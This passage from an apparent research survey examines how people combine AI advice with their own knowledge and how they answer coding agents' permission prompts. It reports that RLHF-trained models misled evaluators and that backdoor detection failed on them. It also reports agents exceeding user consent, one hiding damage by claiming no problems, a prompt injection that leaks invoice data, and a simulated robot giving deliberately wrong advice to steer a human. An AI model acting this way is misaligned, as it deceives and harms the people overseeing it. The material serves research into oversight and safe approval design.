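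Unlike Lang's evaluator, these people could see the whole passage or program and could run the code, but they didn't have time to check everything. The same is true of many people who approve an agent's work, so a principal's view can be partial even if the agent's developer hides nothing from her.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tested a method that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

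## How well do people use what they know and the machine does not?

Even when an agent is accurate and has no bias towards being accepted, the principal has to combine its estimate with what she alone knows. The acceptance rule for an idealised principal assumes that she does this correctly, but experiments with forecasters and radiologists suggest that people often do it incorrectly.

### Averaging at a constant weight

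In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. They expected people to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and to use the same weight every time, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

An invented example shows why people can go wrong when they use knowledge the machine lacks. A shop manager knows that a festival will sell 40 extra bottles of sunscreen. She also reads past sales too pessimistically, so each of her own forecasts is 20 bottles too low. The algorithm interprets past sales perfectly but has no record of the festival.

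| | Sunscreen | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 140 | 100 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 80 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 90 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus the festival | 140 | 100 |

The average of her forecast and the algorithm's is 30 units too low for sunscreen and 10 too low for shampoo. She followed the algorithm too closely for sunscreen and not closely enough for shampoo, so changing the weight she gives it would reduce one error and increase the other. If the festival affects one product in five, averaging misses by 14 units per product, while using the algorithm's forecasts unchanged would miss by 8. She does best by letting the algorithm account for past sales and adjusting its forecasts only for what she knows about the festival.

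In the first experiment, online participants forecast demand for 20 products while they could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25 percent, even when its inner workings stayed hidden. In a third, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34 percent.

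A booking agent could easily apply the first remedy by stating in its proposal that it had checked the principal's calendar and past trips, but not her messages.

Another option is to ask the person a different question. If the manager forecasts 120 for sunscreen and the machine forecasts 100, the machine can't separate the festival's effect on her forecast from the effect of her gloom. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have. It proves, in simplified models, that when people make random errors, this produces more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecasts.

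People seem to have particular trouble switching between kinds of cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's predictions. Some cases were ordinary, and others were outliers, which differed from the AI's training data and needed larger adjustments. Participants who saw both kinds were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Warnings on the outliers reduced this distance by 35 percent, endorsements of the ordinary cases by 28 percent, and the two together by 49 percent. Software can flag a case that doesn't resemble its training data, but it can't warn about a festival it has no record of.

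### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. A 2019 AI model estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray, without the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists saw each X-ray with the AI's prediction, with the history, with both or with neither.

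The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four experimental conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI's prediction and then with it. The last two designs show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed. Most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

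By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history did improve it, reducing the average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4 percent, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent. The prediction helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

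To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

log of final odds = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to her own evidence. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

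For example, suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 20 percent probability, and an AI prediction on its own would multiply the odds by 8. If the AI's evidence is all new to her, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67 percent. With the estimated weights, she reaches only 34 percent. But if the prediction reflects a shadow on the X-ray that she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20 percent, and 34 percent is too high. She makes the same adjustment in both cases because she doesn't account for how much of the AI's evidence she already has.

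Underweighting alone can't explain why the predictions sometimes did harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who gives her own evidence full weight but underweights the AI's always does at least as well with the AI's prediction as without it, because she adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Say that one patient in ten has a condition and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30 percent. Taken alone, that is a reason for concern. But if the AI usually gives 70 percent for X-rays that she finds as worrying as this one, its 30 percent should reassure her. The researchers estimate that 22.5 percent of readings involved this kind of reversal, and the AI's predictions made those readings less accurate on average.

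Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. Under the best plan for one of the two main conditions, the AI alone would decide about half of the cases, even when a missed diagnosis was treated as very harmful. Radiologists who didn't see the prediction would decide most of the others. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

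This plan suits the radiologists as they were, with only written instructions, a video and fifty examples to teach them about the AI. Longer experience might help, and 48 percent of the radiologists already did better with the AI's predictions. The specialists' verdict is also not the same as the truth, although the main results held when that verdict was constructed in several other ways.

AI advice may also reduce people's use of their own information. In a similar experiment, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that without AI, the clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's prediction, their answers in those cases moved away from a fully informed benchmark. Some decline in the history's contribution is rational, because a better interpretation of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the observed decline was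 about 2.6 times the rational one. The radiologists put in no less effort, but they engaged less with the history. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on average, so the loss may be concentrated where the history matters most. A plausible proposal from an agent could similarly keep a principal from looking up a fact that would have made her refuse.

### When to withhold advice

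Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate when it makes advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates a quantity from many small pieces of evidence of equal quality. She has some of the pieces and the AI has some, but each has access only to the average of its own. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's pieces that she also has.

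Let H be the amount of evidence she has, A the amount the AI has, and P the amount that her general knowledge is worth. If she treats the AI's evidence as all new, her average squared error is proportional to

- 1/(P + H) without the advice
- 1/T + 2λA/T² with the advice, where T = P + H + A

The term 1/T is the error she would have if the evidence really were independent, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. When λ is below one half, the advice always helps. When λ is above one half, it helps only if

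A > (P + H) × (2λ − 1)

A weak AI makes a person worse off when most of its evidence repeats hers, because she counts the shared evidence twice and the AI adds too little new evidence to make up for that error.

In the following example, the person has ten pieces of evidence, and her general knowledge is worth another ten. She already has two-thirds of whatever evidence the AI has. Errors are scaled so that somebody with only general knowledge has an error of 100.

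| Pieces the AI has | Person alone | Person with advice, ignoring overlap | Person with advice, allowing for overlap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The threshold here is 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 pieces, so a designer should withhold the advice if the AI has six pieces or fewer. With seven to eleven pieces, the person with advice does better than she or the AI would alone. With twelve or more, the AI does better without her, although she would never make the result worse if she allowed for the overlap. If the overlap were above three-quarters, the person with advice would never do best, however good the AI became.

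Amin and colleagues show that if an AI model improves by extracting more from the same pool of sources, the overlap between its information and the person's stays roughly constant. The overlap falls only if the model gains access to different sources.

The case for withholding advice also depends on how much weight people give it. The person in Amin's model gives the AI's evidence full weight, while Agarwal's radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. At the radiologists' weight, the person in the table would have an error of 49.2 with the weakest AI, slightly lower than her error without it. Underweighting then protects her from counting evidence twice, so a designer who persuaded people to trust a weak AI more, without teaching them that its evidence overlaps with their own, could make their decisions worse.

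A system can also give advice only in some cases. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when they are unsure. Its users outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm acting alone. This result is unusual, since they cite a review of 53 articles in which people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16.

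### Showing people what the AI adds

A designer can try to show which part of the advice is new instead of hiding the advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a piece of information by how much a perfectly rational decision-maker would gain from having it in addition to the person's own decisions. Information that those decisions already reflect has a value of zero.

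In their example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. A man takes his umbrella whenever it is cloudy, and it rains on 40 percent of cloudy days, so his average loss on those days is 30. Suppose half of the cloudy days are cold, with a 70 percent chance of rain, and half are warm, with a 10 percent chance. If he knew the temperature, he could leave the umbrella at home on warm days and reduce his average loss to 12.5, so the temperature is worth 17.5 to him. A forecast that only reports clouds is worth nothing to him because he already knows whether it is cloudy.

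Guo and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI model. Participants improved more on their unaided estimates when the model had more information that their own judgements lacked.

The experiment also compared ways of explaining the prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the features behind it, showing for instance how much the floor area raised the estimated price. A buyer has probably already considered the floor area, so a new version instead shows how the features affect what the prediction adds to human judgement. Participants who saw both explanations reduced their errors more than those who saw only SHAP or no explanation. Because they saw both, the comparison doesn't show how well the new explanation would work alone.

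To calculate these values, the researchers needed people's unaided estimates paired with the true prices. A company that values houses could collect such data, but an agent that books travel for one person would have far less data to use.

### Telling a justified rejection from an unjustified one

In these experiments, people depart from a machine's advice both too much and too little, so we can't tell from a rejection alone whether the person knew better. We can call a rejection justified if what the person and the agent knew at the time, taken together, favoured refusing. A person can therefore reason well and still make an unjustified rejection, for example by refusing the six o'clock flight without knowing that the airline has cancelled the one at eight. A justified rejection can also turn out badly by chance.

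It is rarely possible to classify a single rejection this way, because nobody has a record of everything the person knew. It is more practical to judge many together. Take a large set of purchases to which the agent, correctly, gives a 70 percent chance of turning out well. As in the earlier purchasing example, a good purchase gains the principal 40 and a bad one costs her 60, so the average purchase is worth +10. She rejects some of them. What matters is how many of the rejected ones would have turned out well:

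| Share that would have turned out well | Average value of a rejected purchase | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +10 | Her rejections are no better than random ones |
| 65% | +5 | She knows something, but refuses too readily |
| 50% | −10 | Her rejections are justified on average |

The break-even share is 60 percent. The middle row shows that having some private information in her rejections is not enough. Even in the last row, half of the purchases she refused would have turned out well, so one missed bargain doesn't prove she was wrong to refuse it. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred rejections.

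Agarwal and colleagues likewise compared patients with similar AI predictions. At every level of prediction, radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's prediction gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition by the specialists' standard than to those who didn't. This shows that the radiologists had useful information beyond the AI's prediction, but not that they used it well.

This kind of test requires a record of what the agent estimated before the person answered. It also requires the results of the actions the person refused, which are much harder to get. Nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, or whether a rejected purchase would have worked. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having specialists judge every patient. For software, a developer could sometimes run the refused action on a copy of the files.

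It also helps to know what the person would have done without a proposal. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a causal problem. For each applicant, there is a decision the person would make under each possible recommendation, including none, but the researcher observes only one of them. By randomly varying or withholding recommendations, researchers can compare the average decisions under each. The analysis assumes that a recommendation never pushes people away from the choice it favours. If it sometimes does, some rejections reflect irritation at being advised rather than private knowledge.

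Finally, judging how well people use their private knowledge requires knowing what the outcomes are worth. These experiments mostly concern hidden states, because sales forecasts and diagnoses can be checked against a standard that doesn't depend on the wishes of the person making them. When the goal is hidden, the same data can't show whether the person chose well. A researcher could establish that the six o'clock flight was punctual and the opening session excellent, but only the principal knows what the morning at home was worth to her.

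## What do people accept and reject when software agents ask permission?

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's own computer, ask for approval far more often than a booking assistant does. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of its plans.

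A permission prompt shows one action the agent proposes to take next, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, while a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language. According to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation, Claude in plan mode reads files and runs exploratory commands before it presents a plan. It normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan.

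### Judging a plan against a known goal

One explanation for the gap is that judging a plan requires different private information from judging a command. Suppose a developer asks for a login page, and the agent plans to replace the whole account system. She can reject that plan because she knows what she wanted. If the agent instead asks to delete a folder called "build", the right answer depends on the folder's contents, which the agent may have checked but she probably hasn't. The folder usually holds files that the computer can regenerate, but a colleague may have left the only copy of something there.

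A person who can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones may be right to approve them all. If a safe command is worth +1 to her, a dangerous one is worth −200, and one in a thousand is dangerous, then the average command is worth about +0.8. She could read each prompt carefully and still never refuse, like the warehouse operator who approves every grasp.

Some evidence from software projects fits this explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes an analysis by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 rejected pull requests from Claude Code. (A pull request is a set of changes submitted for a project's maintainers to accept.) Maintainers rejected most of them because of the project's context, such as alternative solutions or the size of the change, rather than because of flaws in the code.

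Developers also report correcting an agent's aims more often than its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65 percent said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 34 percent said they do so when it is about to run a risky command. This doesn't prove that people judge an agent's goals better than its commands, because agents probably misread tasks more often than they try something dangerous, and nobody steps in over a danger they haven't noticed.

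An experiment with non-developers comes closer to a test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Everyone knew the task and saw each action described in plain language. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task and approved 94.1 percent of the required ones.

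People can therefore tell many unwanted actions from wanted ones when they know the goal and understand the request. But Yan's participants had unusually good reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the requests were out of place. An unrequested action can also be welcome. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 7 approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

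### Rival explanations

Habit could also explain the gap between commands and plans. A developer who has approved the same kind of command fifty times may approve the next one without reading it, whereas plans are longer and appear less often. Anthropic favours this explanation and suggests that many users click through prompts reflexively.

A user might also skim deliberately because there are so many prompts. In the invented example, spotting every dangerous command would gain her only 0.2 per prompt, so she should skim if the effort of careful reading outweighs that gain. Habit and deliberate skimming lead to the same approvals, but a deliberate skimmer should read more carefully when the stakes rise.

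Most of the commands may be safe, in which case users could have a high approval rate whether or not they paid attention. If 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a user who refuses only those ten and a user who refuses only one of them have approval rates just 0.09 percentage points apart.

Users can also reject a plan in order to change it. When Claude Code presents a plan, the only option it offers for refusing is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describe going back and forth over a plan before the agent writes any code. A user who likes most of a plan may therefore still reject it, because it is easy to correct at that stage.

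The figures also cover different users and tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, so the 97 percent approval rate excludes people who had stopped answering them. Users may choose plan mode for the work they care about most. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent, but the rise since then could just as easily be due to better agents as to users growing tired of the prompts.

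The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that experienced users also interrupt it more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

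Anthropic's usage data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Commands and plans differ in length, frequency, wording and stakes all at once, and the approval rates don't show what the refused actions would have done.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing. Anthropic then compared the answers with those of its automated check, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run. The published totals imply this breakdown:

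| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands and the check blocked 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 89.6 percent, so the testers added very little to the check.

People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the decline may have another cause, since testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner.

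Many testers may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts. They approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. A lack of technical information can't explain them either, if the commands were as obviously dangerous as Anthropic describes. A coding agent in manual mode asks about most commands, whether or not it has found a danger, so its prompts are not credible warnings and give people little reason to check the command carefully.

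Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to restore their attention. Another group in Yan's experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent among people who saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising.

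The tester study was also artificial in a way that could have made people less cautious. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they might reasonably have approved commands that they would refuse at work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 82.2 percent of the software practitioners they surveyed were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where the testers were working. However, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more cautious.

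Anthropic published the study to support making the automated check the default for new sessions of its own product on most plans. The main comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the version tested then wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work.

That version also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check detects dangerous commands much more reliably than the testers did, but it can be wrong about what the user meant, which the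 user knows best. Anthropic wrote that replacing careful review of every action with the check would arguably be a step backwards, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Data from real use support the same conclusion as the tester study, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those where users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

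In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the announcement, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking for confirmation. Willison also notes that the check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

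### Prompts that hide the effect

The testers approved commands whose text was clearly dangerous. In other cases, even a careful reader can't tell from the permission prompt what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

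The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, approval had been automatic, typically because the user had switched to a mode that allows every action. In 31 (including a few of the same cases), the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command that runs a project's setup script is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a command to build a program could run a malicious package that reads the user's login keys and changes the computer's settings.

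These cases suggest that the agent, like the person, sometimes doesn't know the relevant facts. Of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, 68 percent described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. When neither side knows what a command will do, a longer explanation from the agent won't help the person decide. Willison gives a similar example, in which an agent follows a project's instructions to download files for a test, but the downloading tool steals data. Willison doubts that any version of Anthropic's check could prevent this.

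The 290 reports can't show how often approval fails, because people report lost files and not the times a prompt prevented a loss. The 80 automatic approvals came from users who had turned prompts off and never judged the commands, so they show how people avoid prompts rather than how well they answer them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this avoidance to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session, and to how little the requests explain.

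Their remedy is to let the user judge effects instead of commands. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them and shows the agent what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them before they took effect. Rejecting changes can't undo a password leak, so the system still has to ask before the agent reads sensitive files.

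### What developers say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

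But this carelessness is selective. About 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. This pattern fits the deliberate skimmer better than the creature of habit. However, people may describe themselves as more selective than they are. The tester study suggests they do, since a clearly dangerous command is the kind of request most practitioners say they check.

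Two thirds of the practitioners also said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task they had given the agent. Checking for fit lets a person use her knowledge of the goal when she can't work out a command's effects. For example, she would notice if an agent fixing a web page asked for her email password. But this check would miss the malicious package, because she asked the agent to build the program, and it wouldn't help the warehouse operator, because a grasp always fits the task of retrieving goods.

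Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

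This suggests general carelessness isn't the main problem. In code review, developers have something definite to look at, usually a *diff*, which lists the changed lines, but to answer an approval prompt they have to predict an effect that may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, though the survey can't show that the diffs made them more careful.

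Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of developers who reported no such problem. Wu and colleagues still found this association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so these figures don't measure how many mistakes developers made.

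Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This matters for any agent that tries to learn what its user wants from past approvals. For example, a developer who approved forty installations in a hurry may not want a forty-first.

### Four approval screens

If people approve harmful actions partly because permission prompts tell them too little, more informative prompts should reduce those approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in an experiment with 80 people and 960 decisions.

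Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from.

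Each participant used one of four screens:

- The basic screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact inputs to the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and every step the agent had taken, in order of time.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen, arranged differently. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It highlighted the steps that supported this statement but left the participant to decide whether the action broke the rule.

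Twenty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, used each screen. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's rules, some visibly and others only in light of earlier steps.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
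|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Approvals of harmful requests fell from 66 in 120 with the basic screen to 39 in 120 with the log screen. This supports the idea that uninformative prompts cause some bad approvals, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing the goal from the effect of knowing the facts, because the log screen introduced the user's restriction and the agent's history together. The participants also hadn't written the restriction themselves. People using the log screen spent more than twice as long on each decision.

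The log and consequence screens allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how they arrange the facts. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced these approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The gain in comprehension was equally uncertain. Evidence that the consequence screen saved time was somewhat stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

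The arrangement didn't help with the hardest requests, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. Participants also rated both screens as more work than the basic screen, with workload scores of 44.3 for the log, 43.0 for the consequence screen and 27.3 for the basic screen.

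Harmful requests are much rarer outside the experiment, so each harmful action the consequence screen stopped there would come with more wrongly refused requests and more time spent deciding. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and people approved and refused at the rates in the table, replacing the basic screen with the consequence screen would stop about 31 more harmful actions. People would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend an extra 47 hours deciding. Ignoring the time, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful action did at least 19 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a legitimate one. That is easily true of a leaked customer database but not of an untidy folder. The approval and refusal rates would probably change too, since people who seldom see harmful requests tend to stop looking for them.

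The experiment also assumed that the statement of consequences was correct. In a separate test, the software that traces where a file's contents came from raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement. Someone who relies on the statement above the buttons has less reason to read the log, where the mistake would show.

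## How can an agent estimate what the person will accept?

An agent can spare a person some requests by estimating her answer before it asks. This estimate is the agent's *acceptance model*, the probability it gives to her accepting a particular proposal. The agent can use it to drop a proposal she would almost certainly refuse, or to choose which of two hotels to suggest first.

### The calculation

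Suppose an agent is considering a non-refundable room beside a conference centre, but doesn't know what its principal wants from her stay. It can estimate her answer in five steps:

1. List the goals she might have.
2. Give each goal a probability, using evidence such as her calendar and past trips.
3. Work out what the room would be worth to her under each goal, compared with what she would do otherwise.
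4. Convert each value into a chance that she accepts.
5. Average those chances, weighting each one by the probability of its goal.

The usual choice for step 4 is the logistic function, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for a principal who makes mistakes:

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × V))

V is the value from step 3, and exp is the exponential function. If V is 0, she accepts half the time. The slope k is 1/β in their notation, so a larger k means she makes fewer mistakes. k depends on the units of value, so a developer has to fit it to a record of people's answers.

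With invented figures and a slope of 1, the calculation looks like this:

| What she wants | Probability | Value of the room | Chance she accepts | Probability × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To walk to the sessions | 0.5 | +4 | 0.982 | 0.491 |
| To keep the cost down | 0.3 | +1 | 0.731 | 0.219 |
| To stay with a friend across town | 0.2 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Predicted acceptance | | | | 0.71 |

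An agent that considered only the most likely goal would predict a 0.98 probability of acceptance. Over a hundred such proposals, it would expect two refusals but get about 29.

Averaging the values first and then applying the formula is also a mistake. The error is small here, where the average value of +1.1 gives 0.75, but it can be large. If a proposal is worth +4 to nine out of ten principals and −40 to the tenth, its average value is −0.4. The formula then predicts 40 percent acceptance, although about 88 percent would accept.

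The comparison in step 3 also affects the prediction. If she already holds another room worth 2 to her under every goal, the values fall to +2, −1 and −8, and the predicted acceptance falls from 0.71 to 0.52.

To predict the person's answer, the agent also has to use the value she would assign to the action given what she knows. The warehouse operator who can't see the damaged shelf values the grasp at +49, so she will probably approve it, although the robot knows it is worth −840. An agent with private information therefore needs two sets of values, one for predicting her answer and one for deciding whether the action is good.

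### Trust and attention

The logistic formula assumes that the person judges each proposal on its merits, but she might instead accept one because the agent has been right before. Researchers who study human-robot teams model this as *trust*, a number between 0 and 1 that rises after good recommendations and falls after bad ones.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a search for threats in a town. At each site, a robot looks inside and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear. She follows the recommendation with probability equal to her trust in the robot. When she doesn't follow it, she relies only on her own judgement in the *disuse* model and does the opposite of what the robot recommends in the *reverse psychology* model.

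The choice between these models can change what the robot should say. Suppose the robot has found a threat, her trust is 0.3, and she would wear the gear 60 percent of the time on her own.

| The robot recommends | Chance she wears the gear, disuse | Chance she wears the gear, reverse psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing the gear | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Not wearing it | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Honest advice protects her better under disuse, but under reverse psychology the robot does better by giving her the wrong advice. It can even gain by making her trust it less, because someone who reliably does the opposite of what it advises is as easy to steer as someone who reliably obeys. The robot's best policy in the simulations did this. An extra reward for gaining trust early on largely corrected the behaviour, but it reduced team performance in some cases where trust started low.

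Assuming the wrong model of the person lowers the team's score mainly when trust is low. With an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33, teams whose human followed the disuse model lost an average of 711 points when the robot assumed disuse and 809 when it assumed reverse psychology. With an initial trust of 0.67, the difference was only 16 points. The simulations involved no real people, so we can't tell from them which model describes people better. Disuse seems the safer assumption for a designer, since a robot that assumes it has no reason to mislead anyone.

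Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combine disuse with the logistic formula:

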